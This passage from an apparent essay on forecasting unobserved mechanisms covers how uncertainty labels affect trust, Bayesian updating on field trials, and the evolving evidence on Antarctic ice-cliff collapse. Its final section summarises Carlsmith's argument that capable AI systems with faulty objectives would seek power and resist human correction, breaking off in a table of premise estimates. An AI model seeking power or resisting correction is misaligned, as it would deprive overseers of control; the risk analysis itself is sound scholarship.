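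Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that such readings could dilute the IPCC's message, which is a reasonable worry about "very likely". But if readers also took a low probability for an unobserved mechanism to be closer to 50%, they would think the risk was larger than the forecaster meant.

Budescu also proposes redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new definitions from American answers and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of readings matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most readings still did not match, so a label should include the number whichever definitions its author uses.

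People often avoid exact numbers because they seem too precise for weak evidence. To address this, the battery label shows the three experts' figures next to the average.

### How caveats affect trust

Forecasters may also worry that a caveat will make readers distrust the whole forecast. The evidence suggests that the form of the caveat matters a great deal. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, some also saw a range, and others saw the figure with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Their average ratings were:

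| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences in trust between the first two rows were too small to be statistically significant. Across all four experiments, however, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations but hardly affected trust in the source. Explicit verbal statements reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in the source by 0.21.

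The researchers also tried a range in a live BBC News article about unemployment, where 1,531 readers answered questions. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure less certain than those who saw only "3.9%", but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey experiment on Covid-19 statistics, with 10,519 people. It found that a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in the source.

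Lower trust in an estimate can be a good result when the mechanism behind it is unverified. The battery board should trust the software estimate less than the 2% figure from company records. Van der Bles and colleagues also consider it reasonable for people to trust a figure less once they know it is uncertain. Lower trust in the analysts would be harmful, because the board might then ignore the records-based figure too.

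In the online experiments, adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a figure as more uncertain, so "an estimated 8.5%" would not work as a label. Halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. The battery board may therefore overlook how wide 2.6% to 18.1% is, and the analysts could add that the highest figure is about seven times the lowest.

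These experiments concerned figures such as the current unemployment rate, whose uncertainty statisticians can measure. A grade for the quality of evidence is better suited to an unobserved mechanism. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested such grades in two online trials with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic showing by how much eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on Covid-19. Some versions described the evidence as high quality and others as low quality.

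In the first trial, people who saw "low" rated the information's trustworthiness at 4.11 out of 7, compared with 4.74 for those who saw "high". The second trial added a group that saw no grade and responded much like the "high" group. The "low" group trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. This supports labelling an unverified mechanism rather than including it without a label, since people seem to treat ungraded evidence as though it were good.

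*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three further studies, with 6,489 people in Britain, that tested whether an explanation helps. Participants read an estimate of how many people with a positive Covid-19 test would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was low, and others that it was uncertain. Both descriptions reduced participants' trust in the estimate and their willingness to base decisions on it. Adding a reason, such as disagreement between experts or a lack of data, did not change these effects.

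The battery analysts should still give their reasons. "Very low" may be enough to make the board cautious, but the board needs to know which evidence is missing to work out that it should call the grid operator.

### Does "low confidence" sound like "low probability"?

The most worrying misreading of a label is to take "low confidence" to mean "low probability". A board member who sees "regional blackout, low confidence" may conclude that the analysts do not expect one. American intelligence agencies separated the two because senior readers confused them, but nobody seems to have published an experiment measuring how often intelligence readers make this mistake. Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed national security professionals and found that they respond to different aspects of confidence, but did not test for this confusion.

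The eye-protection trials provide some indirect support for the worry. The graphic showed the same reduction in risk in every version, yet people who saw the evidence labelled "low quality" thought eye protection was less effective. They seem to have taken weak evidence as a sign of a weak effect. If board members did the same with the battery forecast, they would underestimate the software risk. But participants in the trials were judging the benefit of a protective measure, and people may react differently to a warning about a harm.

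Experts may make a different mistake. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who were contributing to IPCC reports. They asked what range of probabilities "likely" and "very unlikely" conveyed when each was paired with high or medium confidence. They showed the pairs both alone and in IPCC sentences. Many of the 346 people who opened the survey skipped questions.

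"Medium confidence" widened the ranges and moved them towards 50%. For "likely", this meant lower probabilities, as the usual worry predicts. But for "very unlikely" it meant higher ones. The tag also made the scientists less likely to give a range that fell within the IPCC's definition:

| Combination | Ranges within the IPCC's definition |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
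| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a wider range is less likely to fit inside a fixed one. Kause and colleagues did not combine the terms with "low confidence", so the effect of a stronger warning is unknown.

If both patterns apply to the battery label, the board could underestimate the software risk while its technical advisers overestimate it. The advisers would have a reasonable argument, since doubts about the case for a very small probability often justify raising that probability. But the 8.5% already averages the experts' conflicting answers, so raising it because the experts disagree would count the disagreement twice.

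Several remedies are available, with uneven support:

- **Putting probability and confidence in separate sentences** is sensible, but Kause and colleagues had no such version to compare with the combined one.
- **Printing numbers beside words** helped in Budescu's studies, which tested likelihood terms without confidence levels.
- **Replacing "confidence" with "quality of evidence"** avoids a word that people also use for how strongly they expect something. In the eye-protection trials, "quality" was slightly easier to understand than "certainty", though trust was the same. The trials did not include "confidence".
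- **Adding that the true chance could be higher or lower** directly contradicts the misreading. But the verbal statement that reduced trust most in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments used almost the same words. Nobody in those experiments saw that statement together with a range, as readers of the battery label would.

The battery label uses all four remedies because they take little effort and do not conflict, but they may not solve the problem.

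Leaving out the confidence statement would lead to another misreading. James Painter, who has studied how journalists report climate risk, told Future Earth that policymakers who hear "low probability" may decide they need not worry. He suggests adding that scientists have high confidence in the severity of the impact. The battery analysts can likewise state their confidence in the cost of a blackout.

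### Will the warning survive quotation?

Labelling a mechanism as unverified, rather than omitting it, gives the warning a chance of reaching people who see the forecast second-hand. Gustafson and Rice (2020) cite evidence that caveats in scientific press releases lead to more caveats in news coverage, although the caveats in the coverage vary in quality and accuracy. However, Kopp and colleagues found that most of the regional sea-level assessments they examined misinterpreted a range that the IPCC had explained in a footnote.

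If a slide drops the label and keeps only one figure, its readers are no worse off than if the analysts had never used a label. Showing only "2%" misleads them as much as leaving the mechanism out would have, and showing only "8.5%" has the same effect as including the mechanism without saying so.

But the company as a whole could be worse off, because people can now choose the number that suits them. For instance, the safeguard's supplier can quote 18.1% and truthfully say it comes from the analysts' own forecast.

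This is a good reason to make the label easy to copy along with the number, but not to drop it. People often copy a single cell from a spreadsheet, so the column heading should be "chance including unverified software fault" instead of "total chance". The analysts can also write one approved sentence for slides: "2% from known causes, or 8.5% if we include a software fault that nobody has yet seen cause a blackout." Someone in a hurry would probably rather copy that sentence than write their own, even though it is longer than "8.5%".

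### Credibility or an excuse?

A label can protect the analysts' reputation when the forecast changes. Suppose the grid operator's records show that the second expert was right, and the total falls from 8.5% to 4.9%. The board might think the analysts had made a mistake unless it had read the label and knew they had expected the records to change the estimate.

In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a similar situation with 800 people online. A fictitious health authority announced, with or without acknowledging uncertainty, that a new Covid-19 vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and the findings later changed. Acknowledging the uncertainty protected the authority against a loss of trust. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes the real concern behind the study. Some experts think officials overstated their confidence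 during the pandemic, and that public trust fell when the evidence shifted.

Some people trust a source less when it admits uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. One IPCC author complained to Kause and colleagues that people often use uncertainty statements to dismiss the reports' findings altogether.

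Readers' existing beliefs may explain some of this variation. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that acknowledging uncertainty reduces trust more when the evidence agrees with what people already believe. An engineer who is sure that the software is dangerous might therefore lose more trust because of the battery label than a sceptic would. Van der Bles and colleagues, however, found that people for and against immigration reacted alike to uncertainty about migration figures. The studies may not conflict, because someone's attitude to immigration does not show what migration figure they expected to see.

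The same protection can make a label an excuse for weak work. If a blackout happens, the analysts can say they warned the board, and if none happens, they can say the mechanism was unverified. They may also feel less need to press the grid operator for its records, because they have already disclosed that the evidence is poor.

The board can make this harder by requiring every label to give the next review date and name the person responsible for getting the missing evidence. After some years, it should also check the company's labelled estimates as a group. One outcome cannot show whether 8.5% was a good estimate. But if the analysts had given 40 unverified mechanisms about a 10% chance each and none had occurred, the board would have reason to think their estimates were too high. Marzocchi and Montanari recommend agreeing on procedures before an emergency, partly because this leaves a record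 that investigators can follow if a decision turns out badly.

### The worst case that everyone remembers

Some users need the highest credible figure. Marzocchi and Montanari note that designers of nuclear plants usually work from the high end of the range of hazard estimates, not the average. The battery company's insurer may want the 18.1% for a similar reason. If the analysts published only the average, they would be deciding for the insurer how cautious to be.

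The 18.1% figure depends on one expert's view of the grid. A journalist could report it as "an almost one-in-five chance of a 100-million-euro loss", and readers might remember that and forget that two other experts disagreed. A vivid description of the blackout would make this more likely. Marzocchi and Montanari report that stories can help people understand small probabilities, but warn that they can also turn information into persuasion.

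The analysts should print the high figure, because the third expert may be right, but only alongside the other two figures, and they should make clear that it comes from one expert of three. Emergency planners can have the full story of the blackout in a separate document, which should repeat the probabilities.

How well this would work is uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues asked people to recall a number just after reading it, so their results cannot show which of several figures people would remember months later.

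### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested a label for a harm that theory predicts but nobody has observed. The closest studies used climate findings, official statistics and Covid-19. Even the "low quality" evidence for eye protection came from studies of people who had worn it, whereas nobody can yet study a blackout caused by a faulty update. Readers might discount an unobserved mechanism much more heavily than the claims in those studies, or find it more alarming because it is new.

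Before sending out its forecast, the battery company could randomly give 60 managers from other departments one of three versions: the full label, "8.5% (low confidence)", or 8.5% with no label. Each manager would estimate the chance of a blackout, decide whether to buy the safeguard, and write a two-sentence summary for a colleague. Two weeks later, the company would ask which figures they remembered. With 20 people per version, the test could easily miss effects as small as those in the eye-protection trials. But if 15 of the 20 managers who saw the full label left "unverified" out of their summaries, the analysts would know they had to rewrite the label.

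## Revising the rating as evidence arrives, with ice-cliff collapse as the case

The battery label lists the grid operator's records as evidence that could change the estimate. When such evidence arrives, the analysts have to decide how much to change the estimate, and they could easily read a new result as support for what they already believed. They can guard against this by writing down beforehand what each possible result would mean.

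### Setting up a signpost

For each signpost, the analysts should record which step it bears on. An update that switched 40 of the 400 sites, for example, would raise the estimate for step 2 but leave grid protection as uncertain as before. The analysts should also record how likely each result is under each competing view, because a result that every view predicts cannot favour one of them, however dramatic it looks.

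Suppose the grid operator replies that it has no records of comparable disturbances, but offers to run 20 field trials on a part of the grid that it can isolate. In each trial, a group of batteries switches from charging to discharging within one second, and the operator checks whether protection holds. The trials provide evidence about step 3, for which the three experts gave failure rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3.

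Protection holds in all 20 trials. The chance of that result is 0.99^20, or 82%, if the first expert is right, 36% if the second is, and 0.08% if the third is. The analysts multiply each expert's starting weight by the corresponding chance, then rescale the weights to add up to one. With equal starting weights, the mechanism's ten-year probability falls from 6.7% to 1.3%, and the total with known causes falls from 8.5% to 3.3%.

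The analysts can work out the other results in the same way before the first trial:

| Failures in 20 trials | Weight on first expert | Weight on second expert | Weight on third expert | Blackout within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 30% | under 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 7% | 81% | 12% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1% | 45% | 54% | 10.3% |

The safeguard pays for itself when the ten-year probability is above 4%, so the board can agree in advance to buy it after two or more failures and not otherwise. The average of the possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the old 6.7%. An analyst who expects the trials to lower the figure on average should therefore lower it before they start.

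These 20 trials are far more informative than another 300 quiet updates, which would hardly have changed the weights. Nearly all updates are harmless, so a quiet one is a very weak test of grid protection.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real disturbance. The third expert might believe that protection fails mainly on quiet spring nights. If the operator runs all its trials on summer afternoons, that expert, like the others, expects protection to hold, so seeing it hold should leave the 6.7% almost unchanged. The analysts should ask each expert to predict the results of the planned trials before they are run, because an expert can always find a reason afterwards why a trial did not count.

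The calculation also goes wrong when none of the listed views is correct. If protection failed in 15 of the 20 trials, the third expert would get nearly all the weight and step 3 would stay at 0.3, even though the observed failure rate was 0.75. When a result is very unlikely under every view, the analysts should stop reweighting and look for a view they have missed.

The evidence grade needs to be revised separately from the probability. After 20 successful trials, a blackout is less likely, but the evidence about grid protection is better, so the grade for step 3 could rise from "very low" to "low" or even "medium". The grade for the whole chain could rise only to "low", because the evidence for step 2 is still ten bench trials.

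### How an ice cliff could collapse

Scientists have for years been revising their rating of an unobserved mechanism called marine ice-cliff instability. The hypothesis is that tall cliffs at the edge of an ice sheet can collapse under their own weight and start a self-sustaining retreat. If this happened in Antarctica, seas could rise much faster than most ice-sheet models project.

Much of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on rock below sea level. Where its glaciers reach the ocean, the ice lifts off the bed at the "grounding line" and continues as a floating ice shelf, which holds back the ice behind it. The proposed chain starts with the loss of that shelf:

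| Step | What people have observed | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ice shelf breaks up | Larsen B, on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks in 2002 | The sudden loss of all the shelves in front of West Antarctica's largest glaciers |
| 2. A tall cliff is left standing | Some Antarctic ice fronts already rise more than 80 metres above the water | A shelf collapse that exposed much taller cliffs on one of these glaciers |
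| 3. The cliff breaks off faster than the glacier flows forward | Glacier fronts elsewhere, such as Columbia Glacier's in Alaska, have retreated as ice broke off | A reliable relationship between a cliff's height and how fast it fails |
| 4. Each failure exposes a taller cliff, and the retreat sustains itself | Nothing outside simulations | Any such runaway retreat in Antarctica |

The fourth step relies on the bed getting deeper and the ice thicker inland, so that a retreating front exposes ever taller cliffs. But ice also flows and sags under its own weight, which lowers the cliff, so continued retreat depends on whether the cliff breaks faster than it sinks. Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of marine ice cliff instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, explain that the ice at the front thins at a rate proportional to roughly the third or fourth power of its thickness.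 If the thickness doubles, the ice thins 8 to 16 times as fast.

A glacier can also retreat without any cliff failing. In marine ice-sheet instability, the grounding line moves back into deeper water, where thicker ice flows out faster, which can also cause further retreat. A forecaster therefore cannot conclude from rapid retreat alone that a glacier's cliffs are collapsing. Sun and Gudmundsson describe the theory behind marine ice-sheet instability as well understood and say that all modern ice-flow models reproduce it.

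### The estimates from 2016 to 2021

In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard added cliff failure to a model of the whole Antarctic ice sheet. They used a simple rule for calving, the process by which ice breaks off a glacier's front. Under this rule, cliffs up to 80 metres above the water lose no ice. Above that height, the rate of loss rises steadily to 3 kilometres a year at 100 metres and stays there for taller cliffs.

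Under this rule, a five-metre change in cliff height can reverse the direction of a glacier's front. A 90-metre cliff loses 1.5 kilometres a year, so if the glacier flows forward at 1 kilometre a year, its front retreats by half a kilometre a year. If the ice then sags until the cliff is 85 metres high, the loss drops to 750 metres a year and the front advances.

DeConto and Pollard found that, with very high greenhouse gas emissions, Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2500. Part of their case was that seas were several metres higher than today in some earlier warm periods, and cliff failure helped their model lose enough ice to explain this.

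Tamsin Edwards and colleagues reanalysed the work in 2019 using a fast statistical approximation of the model, which let them examine many more combinations of its settings. The most likely contribution to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions was 45 centimetres with cliff failure included. Without it, the 95th percentile was below 43 centimetres in every scenario.

Edwards and colleagues also found that, without cliff failure, the model could reproduce Antarctica's ice loss in a warm period about three million years ago, in the last warm period between ice ages, and from 1992 to 2017. This result removes much of the apparent support for the mechanism from past ice loss. It is not evidence against the mechanism, because versions with and without cliff failure both fit the records. The estimates of ancient sea level are too rough to distinguish between the two versions.

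DeConto, Pollard and colleagues published new projections in 2021, after checking their model against more observations. Their median estimate of Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions was now 34 centimetres. In the projections, if warming reached about 3°C, Antarctic ice loss sped up abruptly after around 2060 and was adding about half a centimetre a year to sea level by 2100. If warming stayed at or below 2°C, the loss continued at about today's pace.

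The 2016 projection that Antarctica could add "more than a metre" to sea level fell by about two-thirds within five years, although nobody had observed whether an Antarctic ice cliff would start a runaway retreat. It fell because researchers changed how they treated the model's settings and the existing records. A forecaster who had copied the 2016 figure needed to know how much of it depended on one model and one rule for calving.

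### How the IPCC's treatment changed

In 1978, before the IPCC existed, the glaciologist John Mercer wrote that the West Antarctic ice sheet posed a "threat of disaster" and that no one could know whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Kopp and colleagues recount that in 1990 the IPCC nevertheless called a rapid disintegration of West Antarctica within a century "unlikely", and in 2001 it called a major loss of the region's grounded ice before 2100 "very unlikely". Because of such judgments, the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of its early projection tables.

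The 1995 report was less consistent. It said too little was known about how a collapse might start to quantify the risk well, but still judged the likelihood of a major sea-level rise from it by 2100 to be low. There may have been good physical reasons for that judgment, but ignorance about how a collapse would start does not support it.

By the 2007 report, researchers had published surprising observations that the existing ice-sheet models could not explain. The IPCC withdrew its judgment that the risk was low and left its illustration of faster ice discharge out of the totals. Some people praised this as courageous, while others objected that including some ice-sheet processes and excluding others would confuse readers. The IPCC was right to stop calling the risk low, but a table whose totals omit a large process is easy to misread.

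The 2013 report restored a likely range for sea-level rise, with the caveat that only a collapse of the parts of Antarctica that rest below sea level could push the rise substantially above that range this century. It assigned medium confidence to the judgement that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre. Three years later, DeConto and Pollard simulated an Antarctic contribution well above that limit.

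In its 2019 special report on the oceans and frozen regions, the IPCC described Antarctica's future after 2100 as deeply uncertain. It advised planners that people whose investments are easy to adapt often prefer to use the likely range of sea-level rise, whereas people deciding on critical infrastructure also consider higher values. For very high emissions, the upper end of the likely range was 1.1 metres by 2100.

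The 2021 report published two sets of projections. The medium-confidence set drew on several ice-sheet models and included only processes that the report judged scientists could project reasonably well. The low-confidence set added a single Antarctic model with cliff failure and the expert panels that Bamber and colleagues had run. The report gave this set low confidence because evidence about cliff failure was limited and researchers disagreed about it.

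For global sea-level rise by 2100, compared with the average for 1995 to 2014, the 2021 report gives these medians, with the 17th to 83rd percentile range in brackets:

| Emissions | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.44 m (0.32–0.62) | 0.45 m (0.32–0.79) |
| Very high | 0.77 m (0.63–1.01) | 0.88 m (0.63–1.60) |

Under very high emissions, the added sources raise the median by 11 centimetres and the upper figure by 59 centimetres. A planner who works from the middle of the range can almost ignore them, but someone designing a flood barrier has to account for them. The report calls the medium-confidence ranges "likely" and assigns no likelihood to the low-confidence ones.

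In projections for 2300, whether to include cliff failure matters more than anything else in the calculation. With very high emissions, the model with cliff failure gives a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. Averaging the midpoints would give about 8.4 metres, which falls in the gap between the two ranges. A planner looking that far ahead is better served by both ranges and an explanation of why they differ.

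The 2021 summary for policymakers shows the upper end of the low-confidence range as a dashed curve, which it calls a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". The report defines such outcomes as those whose probability is low or not well known, and Kopp and colleagues explain that "not well known" applies to the ice. The wording is unfortunate because a policymaker who reads only "low-likelihood" would reasonably think that the IPCC had judged the outcome improbable, as it had in the 1990s.

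The low-confidence projections also cover only the low and very high emissions scenarios, because there were too few studies of the range in between, which is where current policies lead. The projections suggest that rapid ice loss would add little to sea level rise under low emissions, but they do not show how much warming would make it a serious danger.

### What planners did with the warnings

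The five regional assessments that misread the IPCC's 2013 range also made little use of the caveat about Antarctica. Four of them tried in some way to allow for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the caveat as its reason. Kopp and colleagues infer that most of the experts already knew from other sources about the danger. A planner who didn't could easily have missed it.

American states and cities then tried other formats. Their choices affect how easily someone can revise the numbers later.

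Maryland's main table went up to the 99th percentile but left out ice-cliff collapse, which was included only in the higher range given in the text below. If the evidence for the mechanism changed, Maryland could revise that text without changing the table.

California's 2017 assessment put a separate extreme scenario, called H++, beside its ordinary projections and gave it no probability. H++ was based on a federal scenario in which the global sea level rises 2.5 metres by 2100. The state's 2018 guidance reproduced the assessment's table and recommended that planners use the 83rd percentile for projects where some risk was tolerable and H++ where almost none was. The separate scenario kept the mechanism visible, but planners in the second group were now advised to design for it without knowing how likely it was.

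In 2019, New Jersey combined several sea-level projections. Its central table gave sea levels with a "greater than 83%" or "less than 17%" chance of being exceeded, which in effect reported the edges of a probability box. The low figures came from projections close to the IPCC's 2013 report and the high figures from the expert panels. The table presents disagreement compactly but does not separate the contribution of any one mechanism, so if ice-cliff collapse lost its remaining support, a reader could not work out how much to subtract.

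In 2022, the federal government lowered its highest scenario for sea-level rise by 2100 from 2.5 to 2.0 metres, based on the IPCC's 2021 report. Any local plan that had copied the older figure would keep it until someone noticed the change, so planners should record which scenario, and which version of it, a design relies on.

Planners can also build revision into the project. In an "adaptation pathway", they start with measures they are unlikely to regret and decide in advance what to do as the sea approaches certain levels. A city might build a sea wall now on foundations strong enough for a taller one, and raise it when the sea has risen by half a metre. To support this kind of planning, the 2021 report showed when the sea might reach levels from 0.5 to 2.0 metres. For the lower levels, the main uncertainty is when the sea will reach them.

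Several of Kopp's co-authors helped write the 2021 sea-level projections, so they are partly assessing their own design. They leave open whether it works and propose judging it by whether later regional assessments interpret the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it.

### Newer simulations of the cliffs

Until recently, every projection with ice-cliff collapse came from a single model with a simple calving rule. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) put a rule based more closely on the physics of ice into three models. They then simulated removing the floating ice in front of the glaciers that flow into the Amundsen Sea, including Thwaites, the largest glacier in West Antarctica. In all three models, Thwaites did not retreat any further this century.

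Much of that result could come from the new rule, under which cliffs lower than about 136 metres hardly calve. According to Sun and Gudmundsson, the ice is currently below that height at all of West Antarctica's grounding lines, although it reaches it a few kilometres inland in some places. Morlighem and colleagues therefore ran a harder test by forcing the grounding line back into the deeper basin behind it, which exposed a taller cliff. The ice thinned and sped up quickly, the calving slowed, and the cliff stabilised. This is stronger evidence against step 4, because the simulated cliff was tall enough to fail but did not start a runaway retreat.

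Sun and Gudmundsson went back to DeConto and Pollard's original rule and applied it in a more detailed model of the same region. They compared several assumptions over 100 years:

| Assumption | Sea-level rise from the Amundsen Sea glaciers |
|---|---|
| Ice fronts fixed in place, with present-day ocean melting | about 30 mm |
| Shelves continuously removed, no cliff failure | about 80 mm |
| Cliff failure, with shelves left in place | about 400 mm |
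| Cliff failure, with shelves removed once at the start | about 630 mm |
| Cliff failure, with shelves continuously removed | about 1.3 m |

Sun and Gudmundsson stress that none of these figures is a prediction. The 630 millimetres is not clear support for the hypothesis, because most of the loss came from Ellsworth Land, where the ice flows slowly and cannot replace what breaks off. At Thwaites and neighbouring Pine Island Glacier, the fronts retreated at first, but within a few years the cliffs had sunk below 80 metres and the fronts were advancing again.

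Researchers can check the rule against existing cliffs in several places where the ice flows slowly. North of the Pine Island ice shelf, the front rises more than 80 metres above the water and the ice flows at about one metre a year. Under the 2016 rule, cliffs like these should be retreating by hundreds of metres or even a few kilometres a year, but nobody has seen them do so. Sun and Gudmundsson acknowledge that the maps of ice thickness could be wrong there, but conclude that modellers should not apply the rule unchanged to present-day Antarctica.

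This is the clearest test in the dispute because the rule's predictions differ sharply from its critics' and can be checked against satellite images. The result is strong evidence against a threshold of 80 metres but much weaker evidence against the general idea of ice-cliff collapse, since published estimates of the height at which ice cliffs fail run from 80 to 540 metres. Raising the threshold to fit the observations, however, means that fewer places could produce cliffs tall enough to collapse.

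The size of a model's grid cells may also affect how much ice it loses. When Sun and Gudmundsson continuously removed the ice shelves in a model with cells of 2 kilometres or more around the grounding lines, the region did not collapse within 250 years. With finer cells it did, even without cliff failure. The coarse model lost too little ice in this test, so the test gives no reason to dismiss DeConto and Pollard's high estimates for using cells of about 10 kilometres. However, in 2021 DeConto and colleagues found similar losses from Thwaites and Pine Island over 100 years with cells of 1 to 10 kilometres, so the disagreement about resolution is not settled.

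### How much should three models count?

The two new studies are not fully independent. Gudmundsson worked on both, and the study by Sun and Gudmundsson used a map of the Antarctic bed that Morlighem helped produce. The three models in the 2024 study also used the same calving rule.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share the same errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that Thwaites would undergo a runaway retreat after losing its ice shelf. If it would, she thinks each of three models has a 30% chance of wrongly showing a stable cliff. If it would not, she expects every model to show a stable cliff. All three models show one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three would miss a runaway retreat is 2.7%, and her probability of one falls from 50% to about 3%. If they share the same error, the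 chance that all three would miss it is 30%, and her probability falls only to 23%.

The three models' agreement is probably stronger evidence than a single result but weaker than three independent ones. The teams may make different mistakes in calculating ice flow, so their agreement is some check on those mistakes, but it can't reveal an error in the calving rule they all share. The cliffs also sank quickly under the older rule, which strengthens the finding because that rule allows much lower cliffs to fail. A simulation by an unrelated group with its own calving rule would add more evidence than a fourth model using the same one.

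### Thwaites is losing its ice shelf

Step 1 may soon happen at Thwaites. In Live Science's *'Poised to disintegrate'* (May 2026), Robert Larter of the British Antarctic Survey said that the Thwaites Eastern Ice Shelf, the last piece of shelf in front of the glacier, was very likely to break up during 2026. Nobody seems to have reported a breakup by late October.

The shelf has been weakening for two decades. SciTechDaily's *The Safety Net Is Snapping* describes a study of satellite and GPS data from 2002 to 2022, which found that growing fractures separated the shelf from a high point on the seabed that had held it in place. As the shelf came loose, the ice upstream sped up, which caused more fractures. According to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, Christian Wild, who led another study, had expected a break-up within ten years, "but never so quickly". His team found that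 the cracks now grow whether or not the ocean melts the shelf from below.

A break-up of the shelf would confirm only step 1, though many people would take it as confirmation that the cliffs are about to collapse. Both sides can accept that the shelf is going, but Morlighem and colleagues expect the front to stay where it is afterwards, while supporters of ice-cliff instability expect it to retreat. If a forecaster had already given the break-up a 90% chance, seeing it happen would raise the probability of the whole chain by about a ninth, for example from 9% to 10%.

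Other bad news about Thwaites needs the same care. NDTV Profit's *The Doomsday Glacier Is Melting* reports on two studies from October 2026. In one, researchers accounted for tides that push warm seawater far beneath the ice and found that Thwaites could raise sea level by up to about 3 centimetres by 2100, roughly double earlier estimates. They also estimated a 60% chance that the glacier will come loose from an underwater ridge by then, after which it would probably retreat faster.

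In the other study, *Thwaites Glacier loses ice even without ocean melting* (2026), Williams, Trevers and colleagues switched off ocean melting in three models. Pine Island Glacier recovered, but Thwaites went on losing ice for at least 150 years. The team had presented this work at a conference in the spring.

Neither result depends on cliffs breaking under their own weight, so a forecaster should use them to raise the estimate for melting and ordinary retreat and leave the estimate for ice-cliff collapse almost unchanged. The only connection is that faster retreat makes step 2 somewhat more likely in the long run, because a glacier that retreats off its ridge into deeper water could later expose taller cliffs.

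### Which steps are weaker now?

Step 1 has become more likely at Thwaites, but the new simulations show that it was stated too loosely. When Sun and Gudmundsson removed the shelves once in their simulations, the fronts of the large glaciers soon recovered, but the whole region lost its ice within about 100 years when they kept removing new floating ice as it formed. They describe a permanent loss of all Antarctic shelves as extreme and unrealistic. The chain therefore needs an extra step, in which something keeps the floating ice from growing back, and the forecaster has to give that step a probability too.

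The evidence for step 2 depends on how tall a cliff has to be to collapse. Cliffs of 80 metres are fairly common, but most of the present ones are not retreating. Cliffs of 136 metres would form only after the large glaciers had retreated some way inland. For step 3, the 2016 rule has failed where people can check it, and no other rule has yet passed a comparable test in Antarctica. Step 4 has lost the most support, at least for Thwaites and Pine Island before 2100.

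The new studies provide much less evidence about the following centuries, when warming could destroy more shelves and the glaciers could have retreated into deeper basins. They also cover only one part of Antarctica. Large areas of East Antarctica rest below sea level too, and their glaciers may behave differently. A study summarised in ICCI's *Risk of Marine Ice Cliff Collapse Depends on Upstream Ice Thickness* found that the outcome varies with the thickness and flow speed of the inland ice, and with the debris floating in front of the cliff. A result for one glacier therefore cannot establish how all the others will behave.

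A forecaster who had included ice-cliff collapse in a projection for 2100 should now give it less weight, but keep it on its own line with low confidence. Deleting it would repeat the mistake of the early IPCC reports, since simulations that make a process look improbable can share an error. Deleting it would not return the 2100 range to the medium-confidence one either, because the expert panels also gave high figures. For 2300, the two ranges should stay separate until someone has tested the mechanism on taller cliffs.

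The break-up of the Thwaites shelf would test the later steps. Before it happens, both sides could write down their predictions for the height of the exposed cliff, whether floating ice will form again in front of it, and where the front will be after five years. If the cliff gets lower and the front advances, as in the recent simulations, the rating for Thwaites should fall further. If the front retreats faster each year even though the glacier is also flowing faster, the forecaster should raise the rating and examine what the three models had in common. If the exposed cliff is only 60 metres high, both sides will learn little about what happens at 140 metres.

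## Unobserved mechanisms in forecasts of AI risk

Nobody can test a forecast of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, because there have been none, whereas glaciologists can test a calving rule on cliffs that exist today. AI systems can also change a great deal in the months after a forecast. Forecasters have nevertheless put numbers on several unobserved mechanisms, and some steps of one of them happened in 2026.

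### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. In the proposed mechanism, power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and understands the world would have a reason to gain and keep power. If its objective were faulty and people lost control of the system, it would resist their attempts to correct it.

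Carlsmith split this into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, then collected reviews, and nine of the reviewers gave a figure for every premise:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 25–90% |
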